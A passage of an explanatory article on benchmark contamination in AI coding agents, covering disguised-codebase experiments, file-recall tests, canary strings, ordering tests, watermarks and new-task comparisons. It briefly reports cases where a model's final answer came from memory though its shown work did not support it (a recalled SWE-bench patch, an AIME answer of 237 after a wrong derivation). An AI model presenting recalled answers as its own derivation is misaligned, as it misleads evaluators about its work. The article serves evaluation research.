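Chen and colleagues gave each agent up to 250 actions per task and averaged the results over three disguised versions. The table compares the original tasks with the versions that combine all four changes.

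| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, disguised | Change in points | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

The drops range from 6.0 to 14.4 points, but the largest is for Gemini, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked solutions. Among the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, the largest drop was 11.2 points.

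All four models kept most of their scores, from about 75% for Gemini to 92% for DeepSeek, so most of their successes did not depend on how the code originally looked. Some of the remaining successes could still come from memory, because a model might recognize a famous bug under new names. The study didn't include the strongest current models.

Applying each level separately showed that names mattered most. The table gives the change in pass@1 in percentage points.

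| Change applied | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Renaming | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordering | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewriting | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Most of the extra actions under the full disguise were exploration, 81.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4-mini took 8.6 more actions per task, of which about seven were exploratory, mainly reading and searching, and the rest were edits or tests. DeepSeek's largest increase was in probing, which made up 31.4% of its extra actions.

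Chen and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek lost less of its score because it explored more. That is plausible, but they compared only a few models, which also differ in overall ability. The limit of 250 actions may also have affected the scores. DeepSeek averaged almost 100 actions with the disguised code, so some runs could have reached the limit before it found a fix.

### The same patch after 217 actions instead of 37

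The Django bug django-11999 illustrates the change in behavior. For a field called `status`, Django automatically creates a method, `get_status_display()`, that returns a readable label for the stored value. The bug made Django replace a programmer's own version of this method with the automatic one.

With the original code, the agent listed the project's files and searched `django/db/models/` for names of this form. The search immediately returned the two relevant files. The agent opened the first and saw that Django installed its method without checking whether one already existed. It looked briefly at the second file, then added the missing check. The run took 37 actions.

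In the disguised version, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method names had the form `render_..._label`. The agent listed folders, went through the Python files and searched the code and tests for display-related methods. After finding the right place, it kept examining the surrounding code, tests and configuration files, and built a small example to reproduce the bug. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

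The quick 37-action run doesn't look like an agent reciting a memorized fix, because the form of the method's name was in the bug report and the faulty line was visible in the file the agent opened. The agent does seem to have known in advance roughly where Django keeps this kind of code, as an experienced Django developer would.

The example is also unusual because the number of actions increased almost sixfold, while the averages for the four models increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

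### The control on new tasks

Disguising the code might make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds recent bugs. These tasks appeared after the model's release, so it could not have seen the fixes in training. If the disguise made tasks harder in general, it should also have lowered the model's performance on these.

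GPT-5.4-mini's pass@1 was 17.27%, or 19 of the 110 tasks, both with and without the disguise. The disguise raised its average number of actions by 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1, compared with a 76% rise on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks inherently harder.

The unchanged score only weakly supports this conclusion. With 19 successes in 110 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes. Losing the same proportion here would mean only four or five fewer successes, and chance differences between runs could easily hide a loss of that size.

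The new tasks were also much harder for the model. It failed 91 of them with the original code, and disguising the code cannot lower the score on a task the model already fails. The 19 it solved may have been the easiest, perhaps because their bug reports made the fix obvious.

The number of actions is better evidence because every run contributes to it, and the difference between 8% and 76% is large. But the two sets of tasks differ in more than exposure. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) reports that the March set covers 41 projects, while nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. The model also used more actions on the new tasks even before the disguise, so the disguise may have had less of a shortcut to remove. Chen and colleagues ran this control with only one model.

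### What renaming removes besides familiarity

Programmers also use names to understand what code does. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that models summarized code much less well without meaningful names, often describing it line by line instead of explaining its purpose. The models also got worse at predicting what code would do when run, even though renaming doesn't change this. Le and colleagues see this drop as evidence that benchmarks reward memorized naming patterns.

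A plausible substitute name can be worse than no name. `QuerySet` suggests a set of database query results, while its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting software. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier experiments on small code models in which misleading names did more damage than random strings. An agent that has never seen Django could therefore find the disguised code harder to understand than the original.

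The control partly addresses this problem, because the new tasks also received substitute names and the model needed only slightly more actions. A stronger test would compare two sets of names new to the model, one accurate and one as misleading as `LedgerSuite`. If only the misleading names caused a large drop, most of the effect would come from lost meaning.

Lower scores and more exploration can also result from added difficulty. In *RepoMirage*, Li and colleagues restructured the SWE-bench Verified codebases without changing their behavior. They routed imports through chains of extra files, placed similar-looking decoys near the file to be fixed and moved constants into separate files. Across eight models, the average score fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files the agents accessed rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The changes probably disrupted some familiar cues, but they also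 required the agents to trace more connections, so either could explain the increase in exploration.

### Familiarity with the project or recall of the fix

An agent that knows Django well should be faster on any Django bug, including new ones, whereas remembering a particular fix helps only with the bug it fixed. The SchrodingerRepo results fit project familiarity better, though they don't rule out recall.

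Rewriting the code around the bug lowered agents' scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points on its own, while renaming, which affects how an agent finds its way around the whole project, lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. If agents were mainly reproducing memorized patches, the rewriting should have hurt them badly, because the remembered lines would no longer match. However, an agent could still remember the idea behind a fix and adapt it to the rewritten code.

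The disguise also affected tasks with no patch to remember. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek on 144 questions about three codebases from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how software works. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and it used 18% more actions. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but it used 43% more actions. Familiar and meaningful names evidently help agents find information.

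In discussing the control, Chen and colleagues add that the number of actions increased more in widely used, long-established projects. If this holds among the new tasks alone, it is good evidence that the model is familiar with the projects, because it could know them without knowing the fixes for those tasks.

Chen and colleagues also have evidence that the models had seen many of the older fixes. In a separate experiment, human experts split each bug report into pieces and showed them to the model one at a time, starting with the most general. The model also received the task's identification number, but no code. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained correct details that were not in the prompt. They placed the results in four groups:

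- no useful recall;
- recall of the affected files or names;
- recall of the logic of the fix;
- recall of the actual patch or its tests.

Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled something from the patch or tests on more than 18%.

Some cases in the higher figure may reflect only familiarity with the project. Someone who knows Django could name the right file from part of a bug report, and later rounds reveal more of the report. Running the same procedure on new tasks would show how often the experts mistake such an inference for recall. The 18% figure comes closer to measuring recall of a fix, but neither figure shows whether the agents used these memories when solving the tasks.

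Two comparisons would help separate project familiarity from recall. The first checks whether the disguise hurts a model more on tasks where the model recalled the patch than on equally difficult tasks where it didn't. Gemini had the largest drop on the 300 most leaked tasks, but without its results on the other 200 we can't tell whether leakage was the reason. The second disguises both old and new bugs from the same projects. The drop should be similar on both if it comes from project familiarity, but larger on the old bugs if it comes from recall of fixes.

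Knowing Django helps an agent with future work on Django, so scores that remove this advantage would understate how useful the agent is there. For a company with private code that the model has never seen, the scores on disguised code may be a better guide.

### Exploring first and recalling later

Extensive exploration doesn't rule out memorization either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a SWE-bench problem for which the model worked out, built and tested a solution. At the end it seemed to "recall" the reference patch, and its final answer contained exactly the same helper functions as that patch.

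If an evaluator had counted this model's actions, the run would have looked like independent work. Finding the overlap would require comparing the final patch with the gold patch, as Anthropic does when it screens its scores. Anthropic describes only this one case, so we can't tell from it how common the behavior is.

It is also unclear whether the recall changed the result. The model's own solution might already have been good enough to pass the benchmark's hidden tests, in which case the success did not depend on the memorized final patch. Or the tests might have required a detail that only the recalled version contained. An evaluator with a complete trajectory could check this by restoring the code from just before the apparent recall and running the hidden tests on it.

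An agent could also recall a fix at the start and still explore, because training may have rewarded it for reading the surrounding code and running tests on every task. The trajectory would then contain many exploratory actions that had no influence on the patch.

### Facts the agent could not have learned from the task

Evaluators learn more from a trajectory by checking which facts the agent used than by counting its actions. If a patch contains a correct name that appeared in neither the bug report nor anything the agent had read, the agent must have remembered, guessed or inferred it. The `edit_only` parameter is one such name, though the wording of the original request made it easier to guess.

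Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often models succeed without such facts. They invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from the first version of each library to the second. Without the code or the rules for updating it, the models met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 attempts. When the prompt contained both, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 attempts.

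In another experiment, a program had eight parts, each of which depended on a random number stored in its own file. When some of the numbers were removed, the agent failed the four tests for each affected part but still passed the rest. With 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 numbers missing, the median agent passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests. An agent that supplied a number correctly without reading it would almost certainly have had prior knowledge of it, because nobody can reliably guess a random number.

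Real names are easier to guess. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested an invented library whose design resembled common practice in two other programming languages. Without having seen the library, five kinds of model most often met three of the 12 requirements by analogy. An evaluator should therefore estimate how often a model would guess a detail before treating that detail as evidence.

The detail also has to be correct. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every number in the eight-part program, Claude Haiku created the missing files in three of eight runs. Those files contained information that wasn't in the task, but the agent had made it up.

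Renaming can produce especially clear evidence of memory, because the evaluator knows which names the model should no longer use. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced some of the names in Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, and asked models to update code that used it. With five names replaced, the models used only the new name in 30% of cases and mixed old and new in 8%. They invented no names, so they used only the old name in the remaining 62% or so. If an old name appears nowhere in the task, using it is strong evidence of memory. But since thousands of programs use Pydantic, this is memory of the library rather than of a particular fix.

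SchrodingerRepo could provide the same kind of evidence. If an agent that has seen only `LedgerSuite` types `QuerySet`, it has recognized Django. To show that it remembered the fix, it would have to produce something found only in the later patch, such as a new function's name or an arbitrary coding choice.

Checking for such details requires the full text of everything the agent saw, including the output of its commands, not just a list of action types. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its edits through short Python scripts, and a simple log of file operations could miss these edits. The search should also cover files that the agent printed only in part and error messages that contain the name.

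Many tasks have no detail of this kind. In the username bug, the report and the existing code contain all the information needed to fix it, so even a complete trajectory might not show whether an agent remembered the fix.

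## Recall tests and canary strings

In a recall test, evaluators ask a model for a detail of a task or its solution but withhold the material needed to derive it. If the model answers correctly, it probably learned the detail in training. In the Bayes calculation, withholding information lowers p, the chance of a correct answer without memorization, so a correct answer is stronger evidence of memorization. How far p falls depends on how much the prompt still reveals.

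### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models saw no code and no list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file that the gold patch changed.

On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks. The researchers ran the same test on other SWE-bench tasks, on more recent issues from the same projects, and on issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. The averages in the table cover all ten models. The last column excludes issues that contain a file path or import statement.

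| Tasks | Number | o3 | Average | Average without paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Recent issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The paper's text gives 53% as the highest accuracy on the other projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

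Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized particular benchmark tasks and were also biased toward the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The table does not support the second conclusion very well. The models did no better on recent issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from the other seven, so they seem about as familiar with NumPy as with Django.

The small lead of SWE-bench Verified over the rest of SWE-bench is also weak evidence, because OpenAI's reviewers had removed the vaguest issues from the Verified set. The difference between old and recent issues from the same projects is more informative. Excluding the Verified set, this difference is 13.5 points for all issues and 17.8 points for those without paths. Some of it could have other causes, such as developers moving files after the models were trained. On the other hand, most of the "recent" issues date from after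 SWE-bench was created, not after the models were trained, so the models may have seen some of those fixes too.

Either way, the models named a correct file for about half of the recent issues. They probably relied largely on the wording of the issue and general knowledge of the project. Grosse named the module with the faulty checks when reporting the username bug, and a Python module's name translates directly into a file path. Naming the right file for an issue like this is only weak evidence of memorization.

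### A second test with two Claude models

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and with two sets of SWE-rebench tasks from 2025. The models received only the issue in one version of the test, and the issue plus a list of the project's files in the other. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar.

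| Tasks | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, where the model does more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. But finding every file is harder when a fix changes several, and they do not report how many files the fixes changed. If the model only has to find one correct file, it does 1.7 times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox.

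Given only the issue, the model named at least one correct file for about a third of the 2025 tasks, which are newer than its training data. This contradicts their other argument, that the task should be logically impossible without the code. With the file list, the model did slightly better on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, so the January issues seem to describe their bugs clearly enough, and the model seems to have mainly lacked the file names. Its advantage on SWE-bench Verified without the list could come from knowing how famous projects arrange their files, from remembering particular fixes, or from both.

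### Reproducing code

In a second test, more closely tied to the fix itself, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again, given the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the fixed functions. For Claude 4 Opus, this share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on recent issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other seven projects.

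A fix often leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model could score well by remembering the old, faulty version. Liang and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the output's overlap with the faulty code from its overlap with the fixed code. Claude 4 Opus's output was 6.2 points closer to the fixed version on SWE-bench Verified, but 2.0 points closer to the faulty one on the recent issues. The model had a description of the problem in both cases, so the difference suggests that it had seen the fixed code for the older tasks. It could have seen that code in any later release of the project, without seeing the benchmark.

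In a third test, the models received only the lines just before each change, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus exactly reproduced at least one changed passage on 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini on 11.7%. The test needs a comparison with new tasks, which it lacks, because some changes are short and conventional enough that a model could guess them. In Ramos and colleagues' study, models correctly predicted the next five tokens of new code almost half the time.

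### How OpenAI questioned three models

OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to get task details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change the target model's general instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers.

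GPT-5 had the solutions, so its questions could have given them away. After each turn, a judge model therefore assessed how much new, task-specific information the target had supplied and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers also read the strong examples they published.

One of these concerns astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library Astropy. Astropy automatically converted a certain kind of data table into a special type, and the developers wanted to stop this. GPT-5 prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to name the file and function containing the relevant condition, and to reproduce the comment above it and the code below the comment. Claude's answer gave the correct file and function and reproduced the comment and four lines of code word for word.

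OpenAI describes this as recall of the change the fix introduced, but the patch it prints only deletes these lines. They were already in Astropy's code, and an agent would see them on opening the file. GPT-5 had also revealed in its question that the fix stopped an automatic conversion and that the condition had a comment above it. The answer shows that Claude had memorized this part of Astropy, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude remembered the fix.

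The patch that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for the username bug is a better example because it included the correct line numbers for both changes, which nobody could derive from the task number alone. But the task number is also the number of Django's original pull request, so Gemini could have learned the connection from the project's public history instead of the benchmark's files.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence, or what happens when GPT-5 prompts the target about tasks too new for it to have seen. This control matters because the target has many turns in which to guess correctly. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing a detail on each turn would have a 79% chance of guessing it at least once in 15 turns. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark creators set aside a random selection of tasks and release them separately. An evaluator could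 then question models about both the public and the withheld tasks to see how often guessing alone produces an apparent memory.

The same procedure found much rarer and less serious contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. This suggests that the models had memorized less of SWE-bench Pro, though they could still have remembered file names, parameters or the general idea of a fix. Reciting a complete patch is also a strict test, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that models have more trouble reproducing long solutions than short ones.

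### Recall on request and recall during a run

A model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it while working. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 often gave the target model the task number and asked what it remembered. In a normal run, an agent gets the issue and the code, but no task number and no request to recall anything. It may never recall the fix, or it may work out the same fix before memory affects its answer.

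Claude Opus 4.5 could recite the lines that the Astropy fix deletes, but in Song's experiment its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, failed the task's tests in all five runs. The two models may not have memorized the same material, and Song didn't let Claude see the code. Still, being familiar with the faulty lines was evidently not enough to produce a working fix.

An evaluator could test whether recall affects scores by comparing tasks on which a model shows strong recall with equally difficult tasks on which it shows none. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison. Its evidence that exposure helps comes from tasks with hidden requirements, such as `edit_only`, where GPT-5.2 mentioned the remembered detail during the run.

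A failed recall test is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a task. The evaluator may not have found the right prompt, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite long passages from its training data. The model may also remember one decisive name but not the rest of the patch. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, further reinforcement learning hid most of the statistical traces of leaked questions, but more than half of the advantage from the leak remained. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes detection as a floor because it can reveal contamination but can't rule it out.

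### How canary strings work

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. After training, anyone can ask the model to complete the string. The method became popular with BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models. Many later benchmarks use a longer string that contains the BIG-bench canary, so a filter for the original also catches them.

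A model is extremely unlikely to guess a canary. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, puts one in every item. Its canary includes 20 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values. If the digits are random, the chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 10²⁴. A model that completes such a string without looking it up has almost certainly seen it in training.

Several models have passed this test with the BIG-bench canary. The essay *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is surprising because Anthropic states in the model's system card that it filtered the training data for this canary, dropping documents and in some cases whole collections of associated documents. It is unknown how the string got through, but a filter that searches for an exact match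 could miss a copy with an extra space or line break. Anthropic acknowledges that formatting differences can let benchmark documents escape its filters.

According to the essay, Google filters Gemini's training data by looking for the text of benchmark questions instead of canary strings. The essay argues that this is weaker because it misses benchmarks Google didn't think to include and online discussions that give away an answer without quoting the question. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini's filtering replied that the method is stronger, since it also catches copies of the questions without a canary, but that they would prefer to use both. The two methods miss different documents, so using both should catch more.

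### What a completed canary proves

A model that completes a canary string must have been trained on at least one document containing it. That document may not have contained any test questions or answers, because blog posts and discussions about AI evaluation sometimes include the string too. Even if the model did train on benchmark files, it may have memorized a string that appears in hundreds of them without learning the answers, each of which may appear only once.

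To show that a model learned a benchmark's contents, an evaluator has to ask the model about them. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4's base model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 BIG-bench tasks. This doesn't establish the post's conclusion that such memorization is why language models do so well on benchmarks. The finding concerns only four tasks, and memorizing a task's code is not the same as memorizing its answers. It also doesn't show how much the model's scores depended on either.

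The test is even less informative when a model cannot complete the canary. If a developer removes every document that contains the string but keeps hundreds of copies of the questions without it, the model will fail the test despite heavy exposure to the benchmark. Copies easily lose the string when someone pastes a question into a forum, translates it or publishes a model's answer to it.

When Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4.5's answers to AIME problems, it found that rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by models had stayed in the training data despite its filters. One problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Claude made a mistake and arrived at 27903/32768, which would give 60,671, but it wrote 237, the correct answer, which comes from the fraction 109/128. Anthropic suggests that benchmark creators attach canaries to their questions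 and that people who publish models' answers attach canaries to the answers.

Canary strings would do little for SWE-bench, because its fixes, such as Django's, were public without canaries before the benchmark existed. Many older benchmarks also have no canary in their files. *Excess Separability* names ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU as examples.

### A test based on the order of the questions

Without a canary, an evaluator can sometimes detect contamination from the order of a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that many test sets have an arbitrary order. A model that hasn't seen such a test set should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, but a model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

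In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator shuffles the questions m times, computes the model's probability for each version and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the original) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffled versions, the original has a 1% chance of ranking first if the model has never seen it. An evaluator who reports contamination only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1% of models that haven't seen the original. None of the signs from an agent's behavior guarantees a similar limit on false positives.

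The simple version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce very small p-values, and it fails if the model happens to favor a few other orders. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the test set into consecutive blocks and calculate for each block i

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled order)

A t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, then checks whether the sᵢ are positive on average. The limit on false positives is now approximate, but becomes accurate with enough data.

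To see how much exposure the test can detect, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven test sets with at least ten copies. It was between 0.16 and 0.48 for the three with a single copy, so the test did not detect them. Further experiments showed that detection becomes reliable at about four copies.

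Oren and colleagues also tested five public models on well-known benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on the easier questions of ARC, a science test, with a p-value of 0.001. They ran 35 of these tests, not counting MMLU, which they analyzed separately. If the models had not been exposed to the benchmarks, 35 independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 3% of the time, so the researchers treat the result as borderline.

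The test's guarantee holds only if the tasks are listed in an arbitrary order. If a benchmark lists them by project and date, a model that never saw the list might also assign that order a higher probability, because each task helps to predict the next. The test also requires token probabilities, and it detects only exposure to the list in its published order. It would miss an agent that had learned every fix from Django's own history, or one whose developers had shuffled the benchmark before training on it. A positive result applies to the whole test set, so it can't show that a model memorized any particular solution.

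### Watermarks that survive shuffling

Newer methods plant a signal in the benchmark before its release. *DyePack* (2025) adds a backdoor, an artificial pattern that a model would learn only by training on the test set. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) uses pairs of ordinary words instead, and its test needs only a model's text output.

The benchmark's creators first draw 250 pairs of common words at random and keep the list secret. A language model then edits the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often, without changing what the questions mean. To test a suspect model, the researchers ask it 20,000 times to write a question. For every possible pair, they check whether the two words appear together more often in its output than in the original benchmark. If the model trained on the edited version, the secret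 pairs should stand out.

Drawing the secret pairs at random limits false positives. Suppose 5% of all possible pairs exceed the threshold in the model's output. About 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should then exceed it by chance. If 25 do, the p-value is below 0.001, because a random list would include that many less than once in 1,000 draws. If the model was never exposed to the edited benchmark, its output can't depend on which pairs are on the list, so this calculation holds however the model works.

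Huang and colleagues tested the method on four open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, after training them on watermarked questions from MMLU and ARC. With a 5% limit on false positives, they detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. Detection also worked when the questions made up less than 5% of the training text. These experiments covered only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training, and the models were trained on the questions three times. In pretraining, a benchmark is a far smaller share of the data, so the signal could be much weaker.

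A watermark can help only with future benchmarks. The SWE-bench tasks are already public, and even if their creators released an edited version, Django's bug tracker would still have the original reports.

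## Rewritten tasks and new tasks

A recall test can show that a model has seen a benchmark, but not how much this raised its score. To estimate the increase, evaluators compare that score with the model's score on equivalent tasks it has not seen. They can rewrite the old tasks, changing the wording, names or values while trying to keep the difficulty the same. They can also use post-cutoff tasks, which were created after the model's training data ended. If the unseen tasks are equivalent to the originals, the drop in score estimates the benefit of exposure.

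### Measuring the fall on old and new tasks

Rewriting can accidentally make a task harder, for instance by replacing a clear sentence with a clumsy one. To measure this effect, an evaluator can rewrite some post-cutoff tasks in the same way. The model has seen neither version of these tasks, so a fall in its score must come from the rewriting. The table gives an invented example.

| Tasks | Original version | Rewritten version | Fall in points |
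|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Post-cutoff tasks | 60% | 51% | 9 |

The estimated benefit of exposure is the difference between the two falls:

(80 − 66) − (60 − 51) = 5 points

Without the post-cutoff tasks, the evaluator would have blamed exposure for all 14 points.

This calculation assumes that rewriting lowers the score by the same number of points on both sets. It might instead remove the same share of successes. The model lost 15% of its successes on the new tasks (9 out of 60). Losing 15% on the old tasks would take it from 80% to 68%, so exposure would explain only 2 points of the drop. The choice of assumption matters most when the two sets have very different starting scores.

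Small sets also make the estimate imprecise. With 500 old tasks and 100 new ones, the 5-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points if all the results are independent, mostly because there are only 100 new tasks. A model usually gets the same result on both versions of a task, which reduces the margin. If the correlation between the two results is 0.7, the margin is about 8 points, which is still too wide to rule out a true value of zero.

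Few studies include both comparisons. Chen and colleagues built disguised codebases and found a difference of 11.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini, though their control is based on only 19 solved tasks.

### What a model keeps when the wording changes

The comparison also assumes that rewriting a task removes the benefit of exposure to the original. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rewording removes much less of this benefit than one might expect. They had a language model paraphrase benchmark questions until a standard contamination filter no longer matched each paraphrase to its original. They then trained small open models on the paraphrases and tested them on the original questions.

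In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce" 16 eggs and Janet "consumes" three. The numbers and the answer, $18, stay the same.

The table shows the results for models with 13 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on paraphrases | After training on the originals |
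|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on test questions kept most of its benefit even when the questions were translated. A model trained on MMLU questions and answers in Chinese scored 80.9% on the English test.

These models were trained on the test material far more intensively than they would be through accidental exposure, with 16 passes over the paraphrases for MMLU. The experiment therefore shows what can happen, but the typical effect is probably smaller.

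If a model that has seen a paraphrase of a question can answer the original, then a model that has seen the original can presumably answer a paraphrase. Changing only the wording would therefore lower its score little or not at all. Chen and colleagues' results fit this, since rewording the bug reports lowered the agents' scores by 0 to 2 points.

Changing the values is a stronger test because it changes the answer. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs, she earns $26, and a model that has memorized "18" will get it wrong. But a model that remembers the steps of the solution (subtract seven, then double) will still get it right. To rule out remembered steps as well, an evaluator has to write a new problem.

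### New questions of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had human writers produce 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without any help from language models, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They kept the new set, GSM1k, private so that it would not end up in training data.

Most of the work went into making the new problems equally difficult. The researchers matched the number of steps per solution and the size of the answers, then ran three checks:

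- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and offered a reward for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, they solved 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones.
- They tested two models whose training data is older than GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found little difference between the sets.

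The last check serves the same purpose as the post-cutoff tasks in the example above, because it uses models that exposure cannot have helped. But these early models could solve very few of these problems, so the check might have missed a modest difference in difficulty. The timed test was also small. Together, the checks make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder than GSM8K, though a difference of a few points is possible.

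Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets. Even models whose accuracy fell sharply could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k, so exposure explains only part of its score on the original set.

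Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the leading models' scores held up on the new problems. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve the new problems even though they had seen the old ones. The researchers favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model. On that explanation, a strong model already solves so many unseen school arithmetic problems that prior exposure can raise its success rate only slightly.

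Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models whose scores fell most were the ones that assigned GSM8K's text the highest probability. The correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the most inflated scores, assigned the text a relatively low probability. The researchers suspect that it learned GSM8K's lines of reasoning from a second model that scored its steps during training. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores showed almost no inflation.

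### Exposure without a measurable benefit

Anthropic reports a clearer case in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the images out of its training data, but when it searched the data, it found the text of most of the questions together with their answers.

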